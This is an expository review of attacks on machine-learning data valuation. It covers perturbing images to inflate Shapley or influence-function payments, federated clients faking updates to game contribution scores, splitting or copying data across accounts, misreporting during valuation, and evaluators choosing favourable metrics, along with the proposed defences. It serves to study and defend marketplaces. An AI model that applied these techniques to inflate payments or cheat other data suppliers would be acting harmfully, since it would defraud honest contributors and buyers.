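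Two of the ratios don't match the shares beside them. Dividing 4.77% by 0.98% gives 486.7%, not 456.1%, and rounding can't explain the gap. A new share of 4.47% would give 456.1%, so one digit may be a misprint. For the Shadow Attack on CIFAR-10, the shares give 224.2%, not the printed 217.3%. An appendix also lists different shares for the text experiment, 0.31% and 0.35%, but the same ratio of 262.9%. None of this changes the conclusion for the images, but the text result is less certain.

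To check whether any small change would have the same effect, Wang and colleagues added random noise of matching size to the images. On MNIST the noise hardly mattered: the share went from 0.98% to 0.97% with logistic regression and from 1.12% to 1.17% with the convolutional network. On CIFAR-10 noise alone raised the share from 0.95% to 1.25%, although they describe the results as nearly identical to the originals throughout. That increase is more than a third of the Outlier Attack's gain there and a quarter of the Shadow Attack's. The careful choice of perturbation clearly matters on MNIST, but its advantage on CIFAR-10 is smaller than the headline ratios suggest.

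The attacks work even if the seller doesn't know the developer's attribution method. On Digits, the same perturbed images at least roughly doubled the seller's share whether the developer used Shapley values, influence functions or TRAK. The Shadow Attack also worked on CIFAR-10 when the shadow models had a smaller architecture than the real model, with a ratio of 206.3%. Full access to the model helped surprisingly little. On MNIST with logistic regression, a seller with full access reached 6.49%, compared with 6.31% for the Outlier Attack.

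Larger training sets often gave larger ratios, though some of the largest are misleading. In one experiment with 16,000 MNIST images, the Shadow Attack raised the seller's share of the money from 0.02% to 0.62%, which is 3,100% of its old value. But the seller's 100 images made up 0.63% of the training set, so the attack only brought an underpaid seller up to a proportional share. The result on Tiny ImageNet, a set of photographs in 200 classes, is more impressive. The seller supplied 0.17% of the images, and the attack raised the share from 0.09% to 1.81%.

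Wang and colleagues report payments but not whether the perturbed images made the models better or worse, so they haven't fully shown that the higher payments were inflated. Images that are difficult for the current model can be worth more as training data, and the Shapley value is calculated from measured improvements in performance. Training models on the original and perturbed batches and comparing their accuracy on new data would settle the matter. It seems unlikely that barely visible changes made the images six times as useful, but the experiments don't rule out a smaller improvement.

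### Why the effect survives retraining

The Outlier Attack raises an image's loss on the old model, but the developer computes scores on a new model trained on the perturbed image. If the new model learned that image well, the image's gradient would shrink and its score might fall again. Wang and colleagues prove that this doesn't happen under certain conditions.

Let $\hat\theta$ be the parameters learned from $n$ examples, and $\hat\theta'$ those learned after the seller changes one example from $z_j$ to $z_j'$. Let $\tau$ be the influence function without its factor of $1/n$, so that a typical score stays the same size as the training set grows. Then, for every unchanged example $z_i$,

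$$\tau(z_i, z_{\text{test}};\hat\theta') = \tau(z_i, z_{\text{test}};\hat\theta) + O(1/n)$$

The perturbed example's score also differs between the old and new models by a term of order $1/n$. So if the perturbation raised the score on the old model, most of the increase carries over to the new one when $n$ is large. With $k$ changed or added examples, the difference grows to order $k/n$.

The theorem assumes that the loss is twice differentiable and $m$-strongly convex, meaning that its curvature is at least $m$ in every direction. It also assumes that the loss changes by at most $L$ times the distance the parameters move, and that the gradients, Hessians and scores are bounded. The proof additionally needs the Hessian to change smoothly with the parameters. Under these conditions, changing one example moves the minimum by at most $4L/(mn)$. The test gradient, the training gradient and the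 inverse Hessian then each change by an amount of order $1/n$, and so does their product.

These assumptions exclude the neural networks in the experiments. Even the logistic regression meets them only with something like a penalty on large parameters, which Wang and colleagues don't mention using. The theorem also covers only influence functions, so it doesn't apply to the results for TRAK or the Shapley value.

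The theorem also excludes outliers that determine part of the model by themselves, because no example can have a leverage above order $1/n$ if the curvature has a floor and each example's contribution to the Hessian is bounded. This matters because training would shrink the loss on these outliers most.

The theorem also does not guarantee that the score goes up. A longer gradient gives a higher score only if it points in the right direction for the test input. A small change in score may also cause a large change in rank, since many scores may lie close to the cut-off. In the main MNIST experiments, 1,000 of the 11,000 examples were new in the second round, so $k/n$ was about 0.09. The unknown constant multiplying $k/n$ could be large enough to make the bound useless.

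Other sellers can lose money even if their scores don't change, because the number of paid places is fixed and the attacker takes any extra place from another seller.

### Outliers that earn money and look suspicious

Statisticians first used influence functions to find outliers, which they then checked for errors. A developer who pays for high influence is therefore rewarding examples that the same method might flag for inspection. Wang and colleagues recognise this risk to the seller, so they keep the labels correct and the perturbations small. But they never run the perturbed images through a data-quality filter, so it is unknown how many would pass.

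A developer could run each submitted image through the current model and reject batches with an unusually high loss, because the Outlier Attack raises this loss. But an honest seller's correctly labelled data would also have a high loss if it contained unfamiliar handwriting or records of a rare disease. The developer should want such examples because the current model gets them wrong. Rejecting them would leave the developer paying for more data that the model already handles well.

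Blurring each image slightly before testing it might help. An adversarial perturbation depends on exact pixel values, so blurring may restore the model's confidence, whereas an unusual image should stay unusual. The closest evidence is discouraging. Wang and colleagues let the developer train on the originals and on randomly cropped and transformed copies, and credited the original whenever a copy was influential. This reduced the Outlier Attack's ratio from 643.9% to 289.9% for logistic regression on MNIST but increased it from 185.2% to 528.6% on CIFAR-10.

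Paying only for validation examples that the model classifies correctly didn't reliably help either. Both attacks still at least doubled the seller's share in all three settings where Wang and colleagues tried this.

Hammoudeh and Lowd's defence against poisons would probably miss these images too, because it looks for an input on which a few training examples have an exceptional influence, and here the gains are spread out. In the logistic regression experiment, the Outlier Attack increased the seller's share of the top 100 places for 98% of the validation images, but the seller still held only about six of those places on average. The developer would do better to look at total earnings. Wang and colleagues show one MNIST image that was not in the top 100 for any validation image before the attack but was there for 105 of them afterwards. An auditor who looked up the highest-paid images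 would find it, but it would look like an ordinary digit.

### Predicting the shared model instead of training it

In federated learning, the server usually scores each client as a whole. In each round, the server sends out the current model, each client trains it on private data and sends back an update (the change in the parameters), and the server averages the updates. Because the server never sees the data, a client can send an update unrelated to its data.

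Xu, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *ACE*, describe what they call the first attack of this kind on contribution scores. They reason that a client will usually score well if its update resembles the average of everyone's updates, and that the average is fairly predictable from earlier rounds. Let $w_t$ be the shared model at the start of round $t$ and $g_{t-1}$ the previous round's combined update. The attacker predicts the next one as

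$$\hat g_t = g_{t-1} + H_t\,(w_t - w_{t-1})$$

where $H_t$ is the Hessian averaged along the last step. The attacker approximates its product with that step from the shared models of the last few rounds. If the correction term is longer than the last step itself, the prediction is probably poor, and the attacker sends the previous combined update with a little noise instead. In the default version the client never trains on its own data. For one small network, the attack took 0.004 seconds per round, compared with 1.10 seconds for honest training.

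The researchers tested ACE against five contribution scores, usually with ten clients, and chose as the attacker whichever client scored lowest without the attack. On CIFAR-10, with clients of unequal size and a score based on the angle between each client's update and the combined update, the attacker went from last place to first and its share rose from 4.5% to 19.6%. When the server instead scored each client's model by its validation accuracy and all clients had similar data, the attacker again went from last to first, but its share rose only from 9.9% to 10.5%. An increase that small would hardly matter to a consortium that pays in proportion to the scores, but the change in rank would matter a lot to one that pays a bonus to the top client or drops the bottom one.

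Scores based on angles have a further weakness, because each client helps to determine the average it is scored against. Xu and colleagues prove that if the combined update is a weighted average, a client can outrank any given rival by multiplying its predicted update by a large enough number, which pulls the average towards that update. In their experiments, when all clients had similar data, doubling the update raised the attacker's share only from 19.2% to 20.5%.

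The attack lowered accuracy by at most 1.4 percentage points relative to honest training, and in some cases raised it. On MNIST, with some clients missing several digits and the server scoring by validation accuracy, accuracy rose from 79.4% to 83.2% because the attacker's poor data no longer entered the model. The attacker's update may then deserve a higher score than its honest one, since it leaves the shared model better off. But the attacker has added no data and is paid for repeating what the model learned from the other clients.

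### Optimising an update against the validation set

A better-informed client can attack the score directly. Pejo, Biczok and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning*, assume that the attacker has the server's validation data and sees the other clients' updates before sending its own. They justify this as a worst case, for example when the attacker runs the server and only the scoring can be verified. The attacker then chooses the update that maximises its own score. They tested this on ADULT, a table of census-type data, with five clients and two scores, leave-one-out and GTG, which approximates the Shapley value.

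When the attacker did this in every round, its GTG score rose by an average of 236% if the clients had similar data and 39% if their data differed. (Unlike the ratios from Wang and colleagues, these percentages are the increases themselves.) Its leave-one-out score rose by 2,120% and 3,862% respectively, but these figures mean little because the original scores were close to zero.

The attacker's update lowered the loss on the validation set, so Pejo and colleagues argue that the client deserves its higher score by the standard everybody agreed on. This is persuasive only if the participants want a low validation loss for its own sake. They presumably want a model that works on new cases, and use the validation set to estimate how well it does. If a client optimises directly on the validation set, the improvement may not carry over to new data, which testing on a second, secret validation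 set would reveal. The attack also needed the full validation set, so hiding even part of it might help.

Pejo and colleagues also tested an attack meant to lower one rival's score, for which 1–3% of the validation set was enough. The attack worked best when the rival's data were unlike the others', but in every case it lowered the attacker's own score more than the rival's. Repeating it over several rounds sharply increased the shared model's loss, so the server would notice.

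Scores can measure data quality poorly even when every client is honest. In another of their experiments, the first of five clients had clean labels, the last had completely random ones, and the other three fell in between. With ordinary averaging, GTG gave 20.3% of the credit to the client with clean labels and 18.9% to the one with random labels, a difference well within the noise. A score based on angles ranked all five correctly, with shares from 21.5% down to 17.3%. It is therefore the better score when everyone is honest, but ACE made its largest gains in share against an angle-based score.

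### Synthetic examples for missing classes

Gao and colleagues' attack (ICML 2026) needs neither the validation set nor a prediction of the next shared model. Each of ten clients has about 3,000 images from only some of the classes, and the attacker adds a small number of synthetic images, mostly of classes that are rare or missing in its own data. A Shapley value averages over combinations of clients, and a client that supplies a missing class can improve many of them.

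The attacker generates these images with a decoder, a network that turns a short list of numbers $z$ into pictures. In each round it adjusts $z$ to reduce the sum of three terms:

$$\mathcal{L}(z) = \bigl(1-\cos(g_s, g^\dagger)\bigr) + \bigl|\,\lVert g_s\rVert - \lVert g^\dagger\rVert\,\bigr| + \ell(z)$$

$g_s$ is the gradient on the synthetic images, and $g^\dagger$ is a reference gradient that represents honest training. Gao and colleagues suggest using the last change in the shared model as $g^\dagger$. Taken literally, this has the wrong sign, because training moves against the gradient. The first term aligns the directions of the two gradients and the second matches their lengths, so that the update looks normal. The third is the model's ordinary loss on the synthetic images, which keeps them recognisable as the intended class. The attacker then trains on the real and synthetic images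 together, checks that the update isn't unusually large or different from honest ones, and sends it.

The main experiments use FedSV, a version of the Shapley value for federated learning. The attacker is the client that ranks last of the ten without the attack. The table covers CIFAR-10, FashionMNIST (pictures of clothing) and SVHN (house numbers photographed from the street).

| Data | Model | Share with attack | Rank with attack | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy with attack |
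|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 16.8% | 2 | 76.8% | 77.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | WRN-28-10 | 7.6% | 6 | 70.1% | 77.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG16 | 11.6% | 4 | 71.6% | 69.7% |
| FashionMNIST | ResNet-18 | 7.4% | 6 | 73.1% | 72.2% |
| FashionMNIST | WRN-28-10 | 8.9% | 7 | 64.5% | 60.1% |
| FashionMNIST | VGG16 | 10.7% | 5 | 73.2% | 69.6% |
| SVHN | ResNet-18 | 9.3% | 6 | 84.1% | 81.2% |
| SVHN | WRN-28-10 | 9.5% | 7 | 75.7% | 77.7% |
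| SVHN | VGG16 | 12.6% | 6 | 83.5% | 81.1% |

Without the attack, the attacking client's share was at or near zero in eight of the nine cases and 5.5% in the other. The zeros are partly an artefact, because Gao and colleagues subtract the lowest client's score from every client's score before computing shares, which should leave the lowest client with nothing. The ranks are easier to interpret. The attacking client always moved up, but the paper's statement that it reaches the upper half of the ranking is true in only three cases. In four cases, its share exceeded the 10% that an equal split would give.

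Accuracy fell in six cases, by up to 4.4 percentage points, so the claim that the attack preserves accuracy is generous. On FashionMNIST with WRN-28-10, the attacker's share rose from zero to 8.9% while the model got worse. This is the clearest inflation in the table, although the drop in accuracy could partly reflect chance, since it comes from a single pair of figures. On CIFAR-10 with the same architecture, accuracy rose by seven points, so the attacker may have earned some of its higher score. The decoder had been trained on images from the same domain, so the attacker brought in information from outside the consortium. Whether the attacker should be paid for that information depends on whether the members agreed to pay for real data or for improvements to the model.

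Gao and colleagues also adapted the Shadow and Outlier Attacks to this setting. The client started in tenth place. The Shadow Attack moved it to sixth, the Outlier Attack to eighth and the new attack to fourth. The adapted attacks probably did worse because they were designed to raise the scores of examples, not clients, and a client's update averages over many images, which dilutes the effect of a few outliers. Copying the reference direction, without any synthetic images, moved the client to seventh. The paper doesn't test ACE, and this is its closest comparison.

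The attack also raised the client's score under leave-one-out, which Gao and colleagues report for only one combination of data and model. Most honest clients' shares fell, while a few stayed the same or rose slightly. Clients that hold real examples of the classes the attacker imitates may lose the most, since a Shapley value splits credit between participants who can substitute for each other.

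### Detecting clients that look too normal

Defences for federated learning mostly look for updates that differ from the rest, because a client trying to damage the model usually has to send something unusual. Gao and colleagues tested one such defence, which trims the updates furthest from most of the others. In three combinations of data and model, its precision and recall were between 0 and 0.02, whereas picking one client at random would score 0.10 on both.

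Xu and colleagues tested five detectors against ACE and likewise found that they did worse than guessing. When all clients held similar data and were scored by validation accuracy, the detector Multi-Krum identified the attacker in only 1.7% of rounds.

If a detector reliably does worse than chance, the server could reverse it and suspect clients that are too close to the average, since honest clients with unusual data look more anomalous than an attacker who imitates the average. One of the five detectors, Foolsgold, looks for clients whose updates resemble each other too closely over time, and it also failed. Xu and colleagues attribute this to ACE's updates being neither too similar to the others nor too different. An attacker who knew of such a test could presumably also add some variation, which would lower its score only slightly.

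It may be more promising to make clients prove that they trained on the data they claim to have, or to score them on validation data that changes each round. None of these papers tests either idea.

### Payments in practice

All these results come from simulations on public datasets. None of the four attack papers reports a company paying a supplier according to an attribution score, or a supplier trying to manipulate such a payment. Pejo and colleagues cite the MELLODDY project, in which competing pharmaceutical companies trained drug-discovery models together, as a collaboration that needs fair scoring, but they don't say that it divided money by score. The experiments therefore don't show how often sellers would cheat. That would depend on the size of the payments, the resources needed for the attack and the penalty for getting caught. The papers measure only the resources, in computing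 time.

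## Splitting, copying and misreporting to gain value

A seller can raise its payment without perturbing any images. It can duplicate examples or split its data among several accounts that appear to belong to different people. If the buyer needs the seller's help to calculate the values, the seller can also misreport by training on something other than what the buyer asked for. Whoever runs the valuation can also change the values, even if no seller cheats.

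### Two sellers with the same data

Suppose two sellers hold the same useful data, and any non-empty coalition of sellers is worth 1. The first seller to join gets all the credit, and each seller joins first in half of the possible orders, so each has a Shapley value of 1/2.

Now one of the two sellers opens a second account and uploads the same data. Each of the three accounts comes first in a third of the orders, so this seller collects 2/3 of the money. With $k$ accounts, the share is $k/(k+1)$. Nine accounts bring in 90% and cut the rival's share from 50% to 10%, although the model is no better.

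Two properties of the Shapley value make this possible. It treats equal contributions equally, so all $k+1$ accounts get the same amount, and it divides the whole value, so each gets $1/(k+1)$. Equal treatment is desirable when every account belongs to a different person, but the formula doesn't depend on who owns each account. Any other rule with both properties would give the same result here.

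The rival can open extra accounts too. If each extra account costs 1% of the total payment, neither seller can gain by adding or closing an account once both have 25. Each seller then collects half the payment, as at the start, but has spent 24% of the total on fake accounts.

A buyer could give up one of the two properties. The Shapley value is one of the semivalues, which are weighted averages of a player's marginal contributions and differ only in how much weight they put on coalitions of each size. Leave-one-out is the semivalue that puts all its weight on the largest coalition. It pays nobody here, because removing one copy leaves the others. The Banzhaf value weights every coalition equally. An account adds value only to the empty coalition, which is one of the $2^k$ coalitions it could join, so the seller with $k$ accounts gets $k/2^k$. That is 1/2 with one or two accounts and 3/8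 with three, so extra accounts never help.

However, the Banzhaf values no longer add up to the full amount of 1; with three accounts against one, they add up to 1/2. If the buyer scales them up to pay out the full amount, each account gets an equal share again and the gain from extra accounts returns.

### Splitting without copying

Extra accounts can also increase a seller's share when their contents don't overlap. *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* gives an example with two sellers whose data are worth 1 together and nothing apart, so each gets 1/2. If one seller divides its data between two accounts and the model needs both parts, all three accounts are indispensable and that seller gets 2/3. The shares are the same as in the copying example, even though the accounts there could replace one another.

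When all $n$ sellers are indispensable, splitting into $k$ accounts multiplies a seller's payment by

$$\frac{nk}{n+k-1}$$

Using two accounts raises a seller's payment by a third if there are two sellers and by 82% if there are ten. The paper concludes from the two-seller case that no rule can both pay every account its exact Shapley value and guarantee that sellers never gain from extra accounts.

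A supplier can also gain, though less, by splitting ordinary data with diminishing returns. Suppose that two suppliers each have two interchangeable batches, and that the buyer treats each supplier as one player. Training on one, two, three or four batches improves the model by 40, 60, 70 or 75 points, respectively. A supplier adds 60 points if it comes first and 15 if it comes second, so each gets the average, 37.5. If one supplier puts its batches in separate accounts, the honest supplier can also come between them, where it adds 30 points by raising the total from 40 to 70. The honest supplier's value then falls to $(60+30+15)/3 = 35$, and the other supplier's rises to 40.

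The honest supplier loses because the middle position is worth less than the average of the first and last. This is the shell-company attack that *Faithful Group Shapley Value* describes. Let $g(s)$ be the expected gain in performance from adding one more example to a training set of $s$, with all examples drawn from one distribution. The paper proves that splitting raises a supplier's expected total if, at every size $s$,

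$$g(s+1) < \frac{g(s) + g(s+2)}{2}$$

Economists call this condition prudence. It holds when the benefit of extra data falls steeply at first and then levels off, as it does on many learning curves. It would fail at some dataset sizes for a model that learns nothing until it has enough data.

The gain may be small in a large market. Tamine, Vono and colleagues (2026), in *An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation*, study one owner among $I$, assuming that performance depends smoothly on the distribution of the pooled data. The owner's Shapley value is then close to

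$$\frac{n_i\, c_i}{\bar n}\cdot\frac{1}{I}\sum_{k=1}^{I-1}\frac{1}{k}$$

where $n_i$ is the number of examples the owner holds, $\bar n$ is the average holding, and $c_i$ measures how far the owner's data move the pool in a useful direction. Splitting the data divides $n_i c_i$ among the accounts without changing the total, so to this approximation it earns nothing. The error shrinks slowly, roughly as $1/\log I$ relative to the payment, which leaves room for some gain even among thousands of sellers.

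Duplicating every example, by contrast, doubles $n_i$ and leaves $c_i$ unchanged. The formula therefore implies that copying doubles the payment, even within a single account, because the duplicated data count twice in training.

### The Faithful Group Shapley Value

The proposed fix for shell companies starts from five axioms for valuing groups of examples. Four adapt the usual Shapley properties to groups, including equal treatment and dividing up the total value. The fifth, faithfulness, requires that a group's value not depend on how the rest of the data are grouped.

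Only one rule satisfies all five, and a short argument shows why. Put every example in a group of its own. The first four axioms are then the ordinary Shapley axioms, so example $i$ must receive its individual Shapley value, $\text{SV}(i)$. Next, merge some examples into a group $S$ and leave the others alone. By faithfulness the others keep their values, and since the total is still the value $U(N)$ of the full dataset, $S$ must receive the rest:

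$$\nu(S) = U(N) - \sum_{i \notin S} \text{SV}(i) = \sum_{i\in S}\text{SV}(i)$$

Regrouping the other examples can't change this, again by faithfulness. A supplier's value is therefore the sum of its examples' individual values. In the four-batch case, each batch is worth 18.75, and each supplier gets 37.5 however many accounts it uses.

Valuing individual examples instead of whole suppliers takes far more computation, because four suppliers form only 16 coalitions but 120 images form more than $10^{36}$. The paper reduces the work by estimating the sum of a group's values directly. For large coalitions, it draws a random coalition in which the group's share of examples is about the same as in the full dataset, then compares the effect of adding one of the group's examples with the effect of adding someone else's. For a group that makes up a fixed fraction of $n$ examples, the number of performance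 evaluations grows roughly in proportion to $n$, compared with closer to $n^2$ for estimating every example's value accurately enough to add them up. The guarantee assumes that replacing a few examples in a large training set changes performance very little, and each evaluation still normally requires training a model.

In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned the image generator Stable Diffusion on 30 logos from each of four brands and divided royalties among the brands. They then split Google's and Sprite's images into two accounts each, one with 20 images and one with 10. Under the ordinary group Shapley value, the combined shares of both brands rose substantially. When the prompt asked for a Vodafone logo, Google and Sprite received higher total shares than Vodafone. Under the faithful group Shapley value, the shares barely changed.

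The ordinary group value can also mislead when nobody is cheating. Using data from 442 people with diabetes, the researchers tried seven ways of grouping patients by sex, age and body-mass index. Each of the three age bands ranked as the most valuable under at least one grouping when they used the ordinary value. The faithful value always ranked the youngest band first.

But the repair makes copying easier. In the two-sellers example, every copy is a player, so a seller who uploads $k$ copies from a single account gets $k/(k+1)$. The ordinary group value would have given that account 1/2. The paper suggests deleting duplicates first and describes a general defence against both attacks as an open problem. Splitting a document may also pay. If its two halves are useful only together, a seller who submits them as separate examples may be paid for both as indispensable players.

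### Grouping copies before valuation

Quotient semivalues aim to remove the gain from copying by treating each cluster of linked items as one player. The buyer links submitted items that appear to be the same, using evidence such as file hashes, similarity scores, licence records or account details. Items connected by a chain of links form a cluster. The buyer then reduces each cluster to a standard version, for instance by keeping one copy of each duplicate, so that repetition doesn't give an example more weight in training. The buyer computes a semivalue for each cluster and divides it among the accounts that contributed to it.

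The main theorem says that extra accounts bring no gain under two conditions. The attack must leave the clusters and their standard versions unchanged, and the division within each cluster must give the attacker's accounts the same combined share as one honest account. If the conditions fail, the paper bounds the gain by the sum of four errors:

$$\text{gain} \le A + L + D + 2K\eta$$

$A$ is the extra share that the attacker gets within clusters, $L$ is the value of material that escapes into new clusters, and $D$ is the change in the values of the remaining clusters. The last term accounts for estimation error when there are $K$ clusters and each value is off by at most $\eta$.

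The second condition is hard to meet in the two-sellers example. All the copies form one cluster worth 1, and dividing that value equally among the accounts gives the dishonest seller $k/(k+1)$ again. Paying only the first account to submit the data would remove the gain, but it would leave the other seller with nothing. The paper points out that one person with two identical accounts looks exactly like two people with the same data. The buyer needs evidence about ownership to tell these cases apart, for example from identity checks, and collecting it reduces the sellers' privacy.

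In a simulated market, eight providers each held 60 examples. The table shows the attacker's payment as a multiple of what it would have received by acting honestly, averaged over 50 runs.

| Attack | Shapley value per account | Clusters from similarity | Clusters from true ownership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split into three accounts, no copies | 1.60 | 1.61 | 1.00 |
| Exact copies across accounts | 1.74 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
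| Near copies across accounts | 1.74 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

Measuring similarity doesn't help against a plain split, because the parts are no more similar to one another than to other suppliers' data. The faithful value handles that case and doesn't require information about who owns what. The paper therefore suggests removing copies by clustering, computing a Shapley value for each remaining unit, and summing the values for each supplier. This should work against both attacks if each cluster has only one owner.

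These results concern only payments. If the developer trains the final model on the raw submissions, the copies will still have extra weight.

### When the grouping is wrong

A cluster can be too small, because the buyer missed a link between two copies, or too large, because the buyer linked data from unrelated sellers. The researchers compared these errors by adding them at random to the true clusters. Without any grouping, near copies multiplied the attacker's payment by 1.71. When 40% of the true links were missing, the multiplier was 1.13, so the defence still mostly worked. Falsely linking 40% of the unrelated pairs raised the multiplier to 2.46, worse than having no defence.

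False links did so much harm because the buyer in this test divided each cluster equally among accounts. If an honest seller with one account is put in a cluster with an attacker who has three, the attacker gets three quarters. Dividing in proportion to the number of distinct items each account contributed reduced the gain at a 20% false-link rate from 1.80 to 1.38. This works only if the buyer has a fixed rule for who owns an item that several accounts submit.

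When items are grouped by similarity score, the effectiveness of grouping depends on the threshold for linking two items. In a test on news articles that a language model had converted into vectors, near copies multiplied the attacker's payment by 1.72 without grouping. Linking vectors with a similarity of at least 0.90 removed the gain. With a threshold of 0.95, the multiplier was 1.78, because many of the near copies had a similarity of only about 0.92 to the originals. On film reviews, thresholds between 0.78 and 0.90 worked, but the multiplier was 1.92 at 0.95 and 2.02 at 0.50, compared with 1.90 without grouping.

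The near copies in these tests were vectors with random noise added, so the results don't show how well the method handles real paraphrases, which could change the vectors much more. An attacker could escape every threshold that worked on the film reviews by rewriting a text until its similarity falls below 0.78, provided the new version is still useful for training.

The paper also gives a procedure for choosing the threshold in advance. In an independent check on STL-10, a set of photographs, the procedure predicted that any threshold above 0.78 would work. The attacker's payment stayed at its honest level at every threshold tested from 0.80 up, but the attack had gained nothing on this dataset without grouping either. The test therefore mainly shows that a loose threshold can create a problem, since thresholds of 0.65 and below doubled the attacker's payment.

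Grouping also saves little computation when most of the data are unique, because there are almost as many clusters as items. One run with eight providers and 800 news articles took more than two hours.

### Misreporting during valuation

In federated learning, a server that calculates Shapley values has to compare models trained on different subsets of the data. It can't see the data, so it relies on the clients to use the right subsets. *Data Overvaluation Attack and Truthful Data Valuation* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) shows how a client can exploit this.

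They divide each client's data into blocks, such as apartment listings from different regions. The clients first train a full model honestly, since they all want it to be good. The cheating starts when the server asks for models trained on subsets. A valuation metric is linear if a client's value for the sum of two performance measures is the sum of its values for each. Under any linear metric, the client's value has the form

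$$\phi_i = \sum_{S} \beta_i(S)\, v(S)$$

where $v(S)$ is the performance of a model trained on the blocks in $S$. The weights $\beta_i(S)$ depend on the metric and on who owns which block, not on how well any model performs. The client therefore knows in advance which models it wants to do well and which it wants to do badly.

For the Shapley value, the weight is positive if the client owns a larger share of the blocks in $S$ than of all the blocks, and negative if it owns a smaller share. For example, a client with 4 of the 12 blocks owns a third of them. If the server asks for a subset with two of the client's blocks and one other, the client owns two thirds of the subset and benefits from a good result, so it secretly trains on all four of its blocks. If the subset contains one of its blocks and seven others, it owns only an eighth and benefits from a bad result, so it poisons its data.

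The Banzhaf value and leave-one-out are linear too, so they have the same weakness. In tests with three clients predicting apartment rents, one cheating client raised its Shapley value by 139% and its Banzhaf value by 348%. Its leave-one-out value rose from almost zero to about 2, roughly twice the full model's value. Its Beta Shapley value, a variant that weights coalition sizes differently, rose by only 15.8%.

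The attack can also make later models less accurate if the server uses the values to select data. Training on the two blocks with the highest Shapley values gave 89.9% accuracy when everyone was honest and 83.5% after the attack. With eight blocks, the difference was less than one percentage point.

Zheng and colleagues then work out which linear metrics give clients no reason to cheat. They assume that each client believes its full, real dataset is the best it could contribute. Then the weight $\beta_i(S)$ must be zero whenever $S$ contains some but not all of client $i$'s data, so that the client's value doesn't depend on any model for which it was supposed to hold back some of its data. When $S$ contains all of it, the weight must be zero or positive, so that a better model never lowers the client's value. Matching conditions on the other clients' weights ensure that cheating can't reduce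 those clients' total value.

Their metric, Truth-Shapley, meets these conditions by treating each client's whole dataset as one player. A second Shapley calculation then divides the client's total among its blocks. The attack had no effect on the metric in the experiments. The client has no incentive to cheat because its total is fixed before the second calculation. But that calculation uses models trained on parts of the client's data, so a client that cares which of its blocks the server selects might still have a reason to misreport.

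Truth-Shapley may assign different values to identical blocks owned by different clients. The number of training runs needed to calculate it exactly grows exponentially with the number of clients and the number of blocks per client. The assumption about beliefs excludes a client that wants both to inflate its own value and to sabotage the full model.

Truth-Shapley also conflicts with the repair for shell companies. It values each client as a single player, so a client can still gain by splitting into several. The Faithful Group Shapley Value removes that gain by adding up the values of individual blocks, but the overvaluation attack inflates this sum. No rule that satisfies the five faithfulness axioms can also meet the condition for truthful reporting. Truth-Shapley seems better suited to a consortium of hospitals, which know one another but keep their records private. A marketplace with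 anonymous sellers could require them to upload their data, which rules out this kind of misreporting, and then use the Faithful Group Shapley Value.

### The evaluator's choices

Even if every seller is honest, the choice of performance measure can change how much each one is paid. *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable* (Diehl and Wilson, 2025) shows that several defensible measures can agree on which model is best but divide the money very differently.

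The scale of the score is one example. Suppose a model predicts prices with a mean squared error of 100 before training, 25 with Anna's data alone, 100 with Ben's alone and 0 with both. If the evaluator measures improvement in mean squared error, Ben's Shapley value is the average of 0 and 25, or 12.5% of the total. If the evaluator takes the square root, the errors become 10, 5, 10 and 0. Ben's value is then the average of 0 and 5, or 25% of the total, so his share doubles even though both measures rank the models in the same order.

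For classifiers, the evaluator also has to decide how bad a false positive is. Diehl and Wilson use a measure called net benefit:

$$\text{NB} = T - \frac{p}{1-p}\,F$$

$T$ is the true positive rate, $F$ is the false positive rate, and $p$ sets their relative weight. Raising $p$ from 0.5 to 0.6 increases the penalty on false positives by half, which favours contributors whose data reduce them.

The evaluator must also decide how to handle coalitions too small to train a sensible model. Ordinary linear regression with 100 input variables, for instance, has no unique solution with fewer than 100 records. The evaluator could use another training method for such coalitions or count them as worthless. One data-valuation package ignores coalitions of fewer than five examples by default.

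Small coalitions strongly affect the Shapley value because a new example tends to add the most when there are few others. With 1,000 owners, coalitions of fewer than 100 owners account for about 69% of the sum that Tamine and colleagues derive. If the evaluator treats all coalitions below some size as worthless, the example that brings a coalition up to that size gets credit for everything learned so far.

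Diehl and Wilson scaled payments to average 1 and measured how far each example's payment could move when they changed one choice at a time. On a credit dataset, changing the cut-off for small coalitions, up to a tenth of the data, moved the median example's payment by about 5 and some payments by as much as 15. They also considered a developer who deletes the lowest-valued 10% of the data, and found that 2% to 5% of all examples would be kept or deleted depending on the evaluator's choice.

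Switching to another semivalue solves only part of the problem. Banzhaf rankings hardly changed with the treatment of small coalitions, because the Banzhaf value weights all coalitions equally and most are medium-sized. They were about as sensitive as Shapley rankings to the scale of the score and the penalty for false positives. Leave-one-out ignores small coalitions, and changing the scale can't alter its ranking, but it can give nothing to two sellers with the same valuable data.

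A dishonest evaluator can search for the measure that most favours a chosen group of contributors. This often takes little extra computation, because most of the computation goes into training the models, and the evaluator can score the same models in many ways. Diehl and Wilson tried 100 values of $p$ and proved that, for several families of measures, an evaluator can find a nearly optimal one with only a modest number of additional evaluations.

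They suggest that contributors agree on the measure together, that evaluators record how they chose it, or that regulators limit the options. Fixing the measure before anyone submits data would make it harder to favour a particular seller, but contributors with different kinds of data would still have reason to argue for different measures. An honest evaluator can use the same search to report how much each payment depends on the choice of measure.

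## Making innocent data take the blame

Defenders delete data that look harmful and may accuse whoever supplied the data. This gives some attackers a reason to make innocent data look harmful. A company could get a rival's records removed from a shared dataset, and a saboteur could ruin a model by tricking the defender into deleting data the model needs.

An attacker frames an innocent training example if the defender blames it because of something the attacker did. Blaming can mean scoring the example as harmful, deleting it or accusing its supplier. Let $B_a(z)$ be 1 if the defender blames example $z$ after the attacker takes action $a$, and let $B_0(z)$ be the same quantity when there is no attacker. Training is random, so the definition compares probabilities:

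$$\Pr[B_a(z)=1] > \Pr[B_0(z)=1], \qquad z \text{ innocent}$$

An example counts as innocent if an honest supplier provided it and the attacker did not alter it. Attackers can frame an innocent example in two ways. Score framing raises its attribution score, while clean-up framing leaves the scores roughly accurate and exploits how the defender uses them.

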